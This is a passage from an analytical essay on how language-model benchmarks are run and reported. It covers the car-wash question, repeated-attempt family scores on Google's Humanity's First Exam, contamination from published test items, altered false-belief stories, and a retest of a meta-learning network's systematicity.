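The curve alone doesn't prove this, because a person who knew that the car had to be there might also be more certain about driving 100 kilometres than 10 metres. But other results support their interpretation. GPT-OSS-120B slightly favoured walking when a tyre shop was 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to give a reason, it chose "drive" only once in ten runs. On a wider set of questions where something has to be at the destination, it was right 32 per cent of the time. Its 16 correct answers out of 18 are therefore poor evidence that it understood this requirement.

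Li and colleagues also tried replacing parts of the question. Changing the distance phrase moved every model towards driving, while changing the purpose had smaller effects that didn't consistently favour either answer. R&D World reported, from an earlier version of the paper, that distance outweighed purpose by a factor of 8.7 to 38. That range comes from replacements such as "100km away" for the distance and "buy a coffee" for the purpose, which aren't equally large changes. With vaguer replacements, the factor for the same six models was between about 1 and 19. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues treat the comparison as only a rough indication that distance mattered more, so the original range isn't a reliable measurement of the cause.

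### Did the models lack the fact?

A model might recommend walking because it doesn't know that a car has to be at the car wash, because it doesn't know where the car is, or because it knows both but doesn't use them. R&D World cites an IBM article that attributes the failure partly to the user's ambiguous intent. The question doesn't say where the car is, so a model could assume it is already at the car wash.

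Jo tested this on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 attempts under each of several sets of instructions. The car wash was 100 metres away.

| Added instructions | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, with facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, stating the situation, task, action and result in turn | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, with both the facts and the four steps | 19 of 20 |

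The facts included that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. If the car's location had been the only problem, these facts should have fixed it, but the model still failed 14 times out of 20. The four steps, a common way to prepare answers for job interviews, added no facts about the car but helped far more, with 17 correct answers instead of 6. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. With both the steps and the facts, the model answered correctly 19 times, but two more correct answers don't show that the facts helped once the model was following the steps.

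Jo also read what the model wrote under "task". In all 17 successes it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in all three failures it described a person making the trip. The model evidently knew that the car must be there but didn't use this knowledge unless it first stated the goal, so the verdict changes from "doesn't know this" to "doesn't reliably apply it without prompting". Since the four steps are the same for any question, a user could add them once as a standing instruction. This small experiment doesn't show whether they help with other questions or other models.

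Another poll, Opper's *我要洗车,是开车去,还是走路去?*, asked the question in Chinese and didn't mention a distance. All seven models chose "drive". GPT-5.4 explained that the car was the thing to be washed, so it had to be there. The poll changed both the language and the wording, so it can't isolate the effect of the distance, but it shows that these models could make that connection.

Letting a model reason before it answers may also help. chorrocks's blog post *The Carwash Test, Part II* describes tests of four GPT models in ChatGPT on 3 May 2026, with the car wash 100 feet away. With reasoning off, all four gave the same wrong answer, word for word. This suggests a shared source, so the four failures shouldn't count as independent evidence. With reasoning on, all but GPT-5.4 were right. But Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in every mode, including the one with extra reasoning, and each result comes from a single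 attempt.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, investigated the same question on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request included figures that could lead the model to start calculating. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't provide a plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 55 per cent of the time, and eight passed less than 30 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues had selected requests that another strong model failed, so these rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

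Some models noticed the problem but carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 mentioned it in about 71 per cent of its answers but still provided a plan in 44 per cent. The researchers took such cases from four models and asked again, either revealing the problem or asking about the relevant fact on its own. More than 90 per cent of the new answers were right. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it, and that the bias was a failure of "elicitation, not competence".

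That conclusion is too broad, because the follow-up covered only cases where the model had already noticed the problem. For Claude Opus 4.6, these were 13 per cent of the requests. In another 41 per cent, it carried out the task without mentioning any difficulty, and we can't tell from the follow-up whether it knew the relevant facts. The result does change the verdict for the 13 per cent, since a model that describes a problem and then ignores it knows the relevant fact but fails to act on it. That failure matters just as much to a user who wanted a workable plan.

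### Related questions and the opposite mistake

If models fail because they don't notice that something has to be at the destination, they should also fail similar questions that don't involve car washes. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a test of 100 brainteasers, includes five such questions. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street. Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40 per cent on the five, and GPT-4o got none right. But five questions are a small sample, and Tang had no scores from people. One of the five asks whether to walk or sail to a dock to have a boat repaired. The answer marked correct is "sail", but a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail.

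Li and colleagues had 14 models answer 142 questions with several kinds of unstated requirement. The models were right 62 per cent of the time when the requirement was that something be at the destination, and 82 to 93 per cent of the time on the other kinds, such as that a shop be open or offer the service. It would therefore be too broad to claim that the models can't deal with unstated requirements. The car-wash failure belongs to a narrower group of questions on which many models did badly.

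But such questions have the same fault as Kosinski's original stories, because one simple rule gets them all right. A model that always chose the more cautious action, such as driving, would pass without taking the requirement into account. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by only a word or a short phrase. In one pair, the object is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, and the right answer changes because only the lamp is light enough to carry. The researchers included a pair only if human raters agreed on the answer to both versions.

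| | Chose the cautious action when it was needed | Chose it when it wasn't needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters agreed. The pairs still show a weakness that the car-wash question can't. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five models that answered the car-wash question correctly every time in Wunderlich's test. In the pairs it never missed a requirement, but it applied one that wasn't there 18 per cent of the time. It switched its answer correctly in most of the pairs, so caution can explain only some of its successes. A correct answer to the car-wash question alone doesn't show whether caution produced it.

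The pairs also help to test proposed remedies. If an instruction makes a model answer "drive" more often, the model may have started to account for where the car needs to be, or it may have become more cautious. Jo didn't include a question to which "walk" was the right answer, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The model's text under "task" makes caution a less likely explanation, but a control question would have given stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues also found that warnings and reminders to check whether a plan was feasible improved the scores of two models. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that had become more likely to reject any request would have improved too.

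Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models and compared the effects on both versions of each pair. One instruction, similar to Jo's "task" step, told the model to break the goal down into the steps or resources it required. With DeepSeek R1, that instruction produced an improvement of about 4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement among the 12 combinations of model and instruction. Some models had little room to improve on the versions where the requirement applied. But GPT-OSS-120B missed 13 per cent of those, and none of the instructions significantly improved its ability to tell the two versions apart.

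A fourth instruction told the models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. It hardly changed DeepSeek R1's share of right answers when the requirement applied, but it raised the share of needlessly cautious answers by 31 percentage points when the requirement didn't apply. A tester who tried the instruction only on questions like the car wash would have missed that increase.

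## Reporting scores that show consistent success

Publishing only a single score can hide a systematic failure that a tester has found. If Li and colleagues had averaged DeepSeek R1's results over the questions where a requirement applied and those where none did, readers would have seen only a drop of about 15 points and couldn't have told that an instruction had made the model needlessly cautious.

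### What to publish besides the average

The invoice model, which miscounts any period containing 29 February, looks quite different depending on what the company reports.

| What to publish | Result for the invoice model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 97% (194 of 200) | Doesn't show which invoices failed |
| Score for each kind of item | 194 of 194 without 29 February, 0 of 6 with it | Small groups give rough figures |
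| Worst kind of item | 0% | One group may look bad by chance |
| Success on every attempt | 97% | The tester must run each item several times |
| The failures themselves | Six answers, each one day short | Developers can train on published items |

The average matches the score for success on every attempt because the same invoices fail each time. The second row shows which invoices fail.

Separate scores for each subject can matter a great deal to someone with a particular use in mind. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) changed the surface form of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The accuracy of six models fell by 7 points on average, but by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. A law firm that saw only the average would expect about a third of the drop it was likely to get. The paper attributes much of the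 drop to contamination, which means that test questions were in a model's training data. But it also ranks science and technology as the most contaminated category overall, so contamination may not fully explain why accuracy fell most in law and ethics.

The kind of item that scored lowest may have done so partly by chance, so the tester should check its score on new items of the same kind before reporting it.

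Results for each item are even more useful, because other people can regroup them. Długosz and colleagues had to rerun 20 models on GSM-Symbolic to get such results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* presents that benchmark's results as a grid, with a row for each of 19 models and a column for each of 1,792 questions. Anyone can use such a grid to find the questions that two models both missed, or to recalculate the scores after discovering a flawed question. Only 39 per cent of the cells contain a result, though, so two models' averages may come from different questions. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

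Readers need the text of the wrong answers, as well as the grid of right and wrong marks, to spot a faulty marking program or a second defensible answer. A sample of right answers is worth publishing too, because a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar once correctly chose "drive" for the car wash, but its reason was the pollution caused by producing food for walkers.

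Publishing items also makes them available as training data. As a compromise, Google published 112 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam and kept the rest private.

### Success on every attempt

The pass^k measure, the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts, comes from tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Kelly and colleagues based their version on an agent benchmark that Yao and co-authors published in 2024. The measure suits agents because many of their mistakes are hard to undo. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong flight has done harm even if it would have cancelled the right one on a second attempt.

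Other benchmarks have since repeated each task, and some, such as GSM-Symbolic, have varied it. Kelly and colleagues wanted to do both, and they know of no earlier benchmark that did so for elementary questions with text and pictures.

Repeating a test multiplies the number of answers required. Six attempts at each of 544 prompts come to 3,264 answers per model, and almost 59,000 for 18 models. A score that requires success on every attempt also falls as the number of attempts rises. With an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each attempt, a model would score 88.5 per cent over four attempts but only 61 per cent over 16, so a report must give the number of attempts.

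### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released the exam on 24 November 2026. Its makers began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by new models and expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts. They used the pilot set to identify 23 skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new questions, each meant to test one skill so that a failure would point to its cause.

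At least one of five models had to fail a seed question in four attempts. The question also had to pass a review confirming that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without special expertise, and that failing it would look absurd in a model that could do so much else. In total, 321 questions met these conditions.

A question could meet the first condition without a systematic failure, because one wrong answer in 20 attempts (four by each of five models) was enough. If every model got a question wrong 2 per cent of the time, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong answer.

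The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts, in 20 categories. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Pictures appear in 79 families, and the other 57 use only text. Some categories are tiny, such as cause and effect, which has only two families, so a model that failed one of them would lose half its score in that category.

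Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without web search or code, giving each six attempts at every prompt. To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts in it correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers call the resulting score family pass^4.

The scores seem to include partial credit, because the best model's 92.4 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 136 families. Passing 125 would give 91.9 per cent, and passing 126 would give 92.6. The usual method is to consider every way of choosing four of the six attempts and give credit for the fraction in which all four are correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five of the 15 possible choices avoid it, so the model would get a third of the credit for that family.

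### The results

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on a single attempt, with 97.8 per cent of answers right. GPT-6.2 Sol followed with 97.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8. The family scores were lower and much further apart:

| Model | Families passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), lowest of the top five | 80.5% |
| Average of the top five | 85.8% |
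| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

Astra failed the equivalent of one in thirteen families, each of which required 16 right answers. On a single attempt, it got about one answer in 45 wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreads the failure rate for families as a rate for individual questions, writing that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries.

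Kelly and colleagues also calculated a lenient score, family pass@4, on which the top five models all got 100 per cent. They call the difference between this and the strict score the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points. They use it to ask whether models lack a capability or have it but fail to use it consistently.

Faisal describes the lenient score as the share of families a model solves at least once. If one right answer anywhere in a family is enough, the gap between the lenient and strict scores can't show whether a model consistently fails some prompts or only makes occasional mistakes. A model that always counts the mugs correctly in one picture and always miscounts them in the other three would get full credit on the lenient score and none on the strict one. So would a model that can count the mugs in all four pictures but occasionally slips.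 Only the results for each prompt would distinguish the two.

Kelly and colleagues classify 73 per cent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). Since 58 per cent of the prompts include a picture, mistakes would have been nearly twice as common on those prompts even if all the remaining errors were on text-only prompts. The combined score therefore probably makes the models look less reliable than they are for someone who only sends them text, and who needs the score for the 57 text families instead.

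Kelly and colleagues found that reasoning for longer before answering helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a picture then reasons carefully from the wrong facts. Rojas points out that rankings can change when companies change their reasoning settings, because the amount of reasoning affects the scores. A report should state the setting next to each score, and a second score with more or less reasoning would help readers judge whether the extra reasoning is worth the cost.

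### Scattered slips or repeated failures?

Single-attempt and whole-family scores together show whether a model's wrong answers cluster. If wrong answers were independent and spread evenly over all the prompts, a model that succeeded on 96 per cent of single attempts would succeed on all 16 attempts 52 per cent of the time (0.96^16). A model with a 98 per cent rate would do so 72 per cent of the time. The top five models scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent on whole families, so their wrong answers must have clustered on particular prompts or families.

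For Astra, which got 2.2 per cent of its answers wrong, we can compare the actual score with three simple patterns:

| Pattern of wrong answers | Families Astra would pass |
|---|---|
| Independent slips, spread evenly | 70.1% |
| The same prompts fail every time, no more than one in any family | 91.2% |
| The same prompts fail every time, all four in each affected family | 97.8% |
| Actual result | 92.4% |

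The actual score is far from the first pattern and slightly above the second. Assuming that Google calculated both scores from the same answers, the small excess means that Astra failed two or more of the four prompts in some families, so its errors there were not limited to a single picture or phrase. At an error rate of 2.2 per cent, Astra gave an average of 0.352 wrong answers per family of 16. If it had never failed more than one prompt in a family, each failed family would have contained at most four wrong answers, because each prompt counts four times. At least 0.352 / 4, or 8.8 per cent, of the families would then have failed, but only 7.6 per cent did.

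Astra gave an average of about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16 in each family it failed (0.352 divided by 0.076). If its errors had been independent, the average would have been only about 1.2. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the average is around 3, if its success rate on one attempt was between 96 per cent and Neon's 96.8. Carbon's errors were therefore probably less clustered than Astra's, but still much more clustered than independent errors would be.

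If a model fails the same tasks every time, someone with a repetitive job can try it on that job a few times and learn a good deal about how it will do. If its errors are random slips, a few successes are weak evidence that it will keep succeeding, and the user will have to keep checking the answers.

Clustering doesn't help someone whose tasks are all different. A person who asked Astra 16 questions chosen at random from the exam would get 16 right answers only about 70 per cent of the time, as in the first row of the table. The even-spread calculation is correct here because each new question carries a separate risk of failure.

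Rojas warns that a model with a success rate of 96 to 98 per cent can still fail most multi-step tasks, but the same reasoning limits when this warning applies. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, a model that gets 96 per cent of steps right will fail most tasks of 17 or more steps, and one that gets 98 per cent right will fail most tasks of 35 or more. An agent that repeats one kind of step it can do reliably may complete far more steps.

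### Why the average should stay

The user with 16 unrelated questions needs the average success rate, because it gives the chance of success on each new question. The average is also right for anyone who can tolerate some mistakes and wants to know how many to expect. A library that has a model sort 10,000 old photographs by subject can multiply the model's error rate by 10,000 to estimate how many photographs it will have to move later.

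The average also depends less on any single mark. One wrong answer in an otherwise perfect family would lower a model's average on Humanity's First Exam by about 0.03 points, but it would lower the family score under the partial-credit method by about 0.49 points, 16 times as much. A typing error in an answer key or a fault in the marking program could therefore distort the family score much more.

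All-attempts scores also compare weak models poorly. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 60 per cent of them would pass 16 in a row only 0.03 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds on 70 per cent would do so only 0.3 per cent of the time. On a benchmark of 136 families, both would probably score zero, so a developer who improved a model from 60 to 70 per cent would see no progress.

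The top five models are within about 2 points of one another on a single attempt, while their family scores differ by up to 12. The larger gaps aren't necessarily better evidence that the models differ. Suppose two models succeed on 97 and 98 per cent of attempts, with each attempt independent, and each model tries 544 prompts four times. Their expected averages differ by 1 point and their expected family scores by 11. From averages to family scores, random variation increases by a slightly larger factor than the gap does, so the difference in averages is about 2.1 times its standard error and the difference in family scores about 1.9 times. In this example, the average is slightly better at telling the models apart.

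The family score is worth publishing because, unlike the average, it measures whether a model can be trusted with the same kind of task repeatedly. Reporting both scores also lets readers do calculations like the one for Astra. Kelly and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the family score by resampling whole families rather than single prompts, much as Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates.

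### How the choice of questions affects the scores

The exam includes only simple tasks that at least one of the five models in the selection panel failed, and on which a failure would be interesting enough to share. A family score of 85.8 per cent therefore doesn't mean that leading models are unreliable on 14 per cent of simple tasks.

The selection may also have affected the ranking. The panel consisted of two Gemini models, two Claude models and one OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. If models from the same company share weaknesses, a question that exposed a weakness specific to Google's or Anthropic's models had two chances of entering the exam, while one that exposed a weakness specific to OpenAI's models had only one. That could have helped OpenAI's newer models take the first two places. Each model's scores on the questions that each panel member failed would show how much this mattered.

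People's scores are hard to compare with the models'. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt. If that average covers the same seeds, one of the four raters got about 37 per cent of them wrong. The top five models scored higher than the raters' average on a single attempt, although the models' figures cover the variations as well as the seeds. Some of the raters' mistakes may have been carelessness, but so may some of the mistakes we call unreliability in a model. Without human scores for all 16 answers in a family, we can't say whether people would have been more consistent than Astra.

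The raters provide some protection against wrong answer keys, at least for the seeds, which are a quarter of the prompts. This matters because a few wrong keys could account for most of the gap between Astra's score and a perfect one. If 11 of the 544 prompts (2 per cent) had wrong keys and each was in a different family, a model that never made a mistake would pass only 91.9 per cent of families, slightly fewer than Astra did. Publishing Astra's wrong answers would help to rule out this explanation.

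Google sells some of the models it tested, so it has an interest in the results. A competitor's model came first, which is somewhat reassuring, but a company can still influence a benchmark in less visible ways, such as by choosing the categories, the selection panel or the reasoning settings, even without intending any bias. Outsiders can inspect the 112 public prompts and run their own models on them, but for the other 432 they have to rely on Google's answer key and marking.

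## Judging a later model that passes the known failures

The 112 prompts that Google published will be a weaker test of next year's models than of this year's, because developers can now train on them. The same is true of any failure once it is public. A later model may pass because it has gained the capability, because the items or close copies of them were in its training data (contamination), or because its developers trained it on many similar items.

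Suppose the invoice company posts its six leap-day errors online, and a year later a new model gets all six invoices right. To find out why, the company can try new invoices that include 29 February. It can also set a different task that depends on whether the year is a leap year, such as finding the date 30 days after 10 February, which is 11 March in 2028 but 12 March in 2027.

| Why the model passes | Six published invoices | New leap-day invoices | Finding a date in 2028 |
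|---|---|---|---|
| It memorised the published answers | right | mostly wrong | mostly wrong |
| It trained on many leap-day invoices and learned only to handle those | right | right | mostly wrong |
| It can do calendar arithmetic with leap years | right | right | right |

Testing the model on new invoices can reveal memorised answers, but testers need a new kind of item to find out whether the model learned anything beyond the kind it trained on.

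Training on known failures is a legitimate way for a model to learn, just as people learn from corrected mistakes. A model trained on enough leap-day invoices might learn the rule for leap years. The tester has to find out whether the model also succeeds on cases that differ from those it trained on. KataGo became harder to beat after training on positions from the attacks, but it still lost to an attacker that built a larger ring.

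### Comparing old items with new ones

Researchers can look for contamination directly if a model's developers publish its training data. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, did this for two open model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and found that the training data did not include the false-belief stories they used. Most companies keep their data secret, which makes contamination "virtually impossible" to detect, according to Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. For most leading models, testers therefore have to compare scores on old and new items.

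If a model gets 95 per cent of the published items right and 85 per cent of the new ones, it may have memorised some published answers, or the new items may be harder. The tester can check by giving both sets to people who have seen neither, or to a model that finished training before the first set came out. If they also score ten points lower on the new items, difficulty probably explains the gap. An old model is useful for this only if it gets a fair share of the items right, because a model that fails nearly everything will score about the same on easy and hard sets. It must also still be available, and Trott and colleagues point out that OpenAI has retired text-davinci-002, one of the models in the early false-belief studies.

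A better method is to write 200 items together, publish 100 of them chosen at random, and keep the rest private. The two halves should then be about equally hard, so a later model that does much better on the published half was probably trained on it. For a model that gets about 90 per cent right, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a gap of less than 8 points could easily be chance. Equal scores make large-scale memorising unlikely, but developers could still have studied the published half and trained the model on thousands of similar items.

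Private items have drawbacks too. A tester who runs them on a company's servers has to send the company the text, and needs a promise that the company won't train on it. Readers also can't check private items for ambiguity or wrong answers, just as they can't check the prompts that Google kept back. An independent reviewer can inspect the items before the test, and the tester can release them afterward.

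### Why Ullman published no generator

Ullman withheld a generator of variations because developers could train a model on its output. He suspected that models might be learning "a smooth tiling of the space of possible examples", which means covering the likely questions with so many solved cases that a new question is nearly always similar to an old one. Training on a complete list of failures would help fill the gaps in that coverage.

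He compared testing these models to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth must fill a leaking basin. By the time a tester has shown that one model lacks an ability, someone is already claiming that the next model has it.

Because of his choice, other researchers couldn't measure how often his kinds of change caused failures until Shapira and colleagues wrote their own larger set. If everyone followed his example, readers would have to trust a critic's claim about how widespread a failure was.

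A sceptic who never publishes a complete test can always ask for another variation. If a model passes every known variation, the sceptic can say that it trained on them and write new ones. Eventually the model will get one wrong, even if it has the capability.

### What a fair sceptic should commit to

Before testing a new model, a fair sceptic should write down the claim in dispute, the kinds of change to try, the number of items, and the score that will count as a pass. The pass score should allow for slips, and people's scores on the same items are a good guide for setting it. The sceptic can keep the items secret until the test but should leave a copy with someone both sides trust.

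The sceptic should also say which conclusion they will give up if the model passes. They may still want another test afterwards, but they should name the doubt it would settle, and they can't ignore the earlier pass. The model's defenders should likewise agree in advance that the items are fair and say which failures would change their minds.

Some doubts are about how a model works, and no test score can remove them. Ullman describes a detector that plays a recorded "have a nice day". We can ignore the recording, although it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words and meant them. A sceptic with this kind of doubt should say so before the test. They can then accept that a model can predict what people believe across a wide range of stories, and still deny that it has theory of mind.

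Sceptics should also say what evidence about the model's workings they would accept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study of two small models in which researchers could read off, from the models' internal activity, both what a character in a story believed and what was actually true. The signal for the truth was fairly stable, but the signal for the character's belief shifted when the researchers changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. If both signals stayed stable under such changes in a later model, a sceptic could agree to count that in the model's favour.

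### Newer models on altered false-belief stories

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore introduces new stories based on his changes. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but is labeled "nike shoes". In another, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase.

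The reported results cover seven of Ullman's eight changes, with one story and two questions for each. A model got full marks if its answer and its reasoning were both right, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked to explain.

| Model | Five other changes | Moved object, transparent containers | Moved object, "on" instead of "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0% |
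| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% | 0% |

On five of the changes, these models did far better than GPT-3.5 did on Ullman's versions. Reasoning before answering seems to have helped Claude, although ten questions are too few to say by how much. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe a box contained Nike shoes, even though Jake had filled it with toys and written the label himself. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

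The researchers suggest that the other two changes are hard because the reader has to picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on the task with the transparent shoe box.

A simpler explanation is that the flower stories are flawed. Ullman's "on" story included the sentence "John looks around the room", but the new one has no equivalent. Adu walks in, and the last thing the reader learns is that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. Someone could reasonably answer that he still thinks the flower is on the chest. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the stories on people, so these scores of zero are weak evidence of a missing capability.

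They also reprint another team's results from a larger test modelled on the story of Sally and Anne. In some of its stories the character has a false belief, and in others a true one. OpenAI's o3-mini can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and the effort changed its scores in a revealing way:

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
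| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The average hardly changed, but the model went from mediocre results on both kinds of story to near-perfect results on false-belief stories and very poor results on true-belief ones. A tester who used only false-belief stories would have reported a great improvement. The larger model o1, at high effort, had the same weakness in a milder form, scoring 97 per cent on false-belief stories and 49 per cent on true-belief ones.

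Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 17 open models. They used the same 192 false-belief passages as Jones and colleagues. In half of the passages, the character sees the object move. Larger models did better when the character had a false belief but worse when the belief was true. The models were also more likely to assume that the character was mistaken after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John goes to get the book from the".

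The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to say "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong and "Alex knows" when Alex is right. The models seem to have learned this from ordinary text, since the pattern appeared in OLMo 2 during its initial training. The stories weren't in that training data, so a model can pass for a poor reason even when contamination is ruled out. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" pushes people towards the same mistake. When they tested 41 open models on these passages, the best got 74.5 per cent right, compared with 82.7 per cent for people, but they didn't test the strongest commercial models.

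A new kind of task gives stronger evidence than another rewritten story. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and carry out actions that would lead someone to hold a particular belief. On the tasks that involved a false belief, the published differences between scores imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48 per cent. Claude's score wasn't significantly different from people's. Memorised answers to Sally-and-Anne stories would help little with this task, so they can't easily explain GPT-5's result. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't settle what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

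### A network that learned invented languages

Testers can rarely find out exactly what a model trained on, but in one well-known case the researchers released both their small network and their code. The case grew out of a dispute that began in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity, and argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met this challenge by training a network on many small exercises in combining words.

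In each exercise, the network receives phrases in an invented language, each with its meaning shown as a row of coloured discs. Some words name colours and others are instructions. If "fep" means a blue disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three blue discs. The network must then interpret a new phrase. One colour word appears only on its own in the examples, so the network has to combine it with the instructions for the first time.

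The main test used three instructions. In English words, "blue thrice" means three blue discs, "red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "red after blue" means blue, red.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, 2026) retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as "perfectly systematic". They changed only the phrase to interpret, not the examples, and used the original code to generate 100 phrases. They tried each phrase with many different pairings of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes wrong on 24 and always wrong on 25.

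Suppose blue is the colour that appears only on its own in the examples. The network had correctly interpreted "blue surround blue after blue thrice". In one test, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first word to "red", so the answer should have been three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network gave this answer for 46 per cent of 4,320 pairings. Another 24 per cent of its answers fitted a different grouping of the words, which a lenient marker might accept, but the remaining 30 per cent fitted no grouping. The original phrase couldn't have revealed this kind of grouping mistake, because it means six blue discs under either grouping.

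The network's success also depended on which colour was new. It was right 62 per cent of the time when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow, although the rules are the same for every colour.

A further test changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repeats. During training, instructions had always produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn new meanings within that range, though less reliably for higher numbers, but it couldn't learn to produce one disc or nine. It failed even when the examples included the same phrase and it only had to copy the answer. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) notes that the set-up limits answers to eight discs. That limit could explain the failure at nine discs but not the failure at one.

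Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of exercises. One was trained without any instructions that produced four discs, and it couldn't reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included both shorter and longer rows. We would expect this if Lake and Baroni's training had taught the network to handle particular kinds of instruction rather than to combine words in a general way.

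Woydt and colleagues found a related problem in another version of the network. In 179 of the 200 exercises that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check it, the combination of instructions had already occurred in training, with different words and colours. A high score on those exercises could therefore come partly from recognising familiar combinations. On its three worst exercises, the network was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time.

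Goodale and Mascarenhas report only one response from the original researchers. Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case their order had caused the network's failure. Shuffling raised its accuracy on the altered phrase from 46 to 64 per cent, or to 86 per cent if the other grouping also counts as correct. The order therefore explained part of the failure, but Goodale and Mascarenhas reasonably count sensitivity to order as a weakness too.

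In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), Lake takes a more cautious position than he did in 2023. He and his co-authors acknowledge that small changes to an input can still alter a network's behaviour in unexpected ways. But they argue that the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever, and that people don't combine ideas perfectly either.

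Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even perfect scores wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic. That is a fair reading of the 1988 challenge, but no test of behaviour could meet it. Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiments refute the narrower claim that this network is perfectly systematic. They didn't test people on the altered phrases, so they don't settle whether the network is as systematic as people are. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and think Lake and Baroni should have tested more widely before announcing success.
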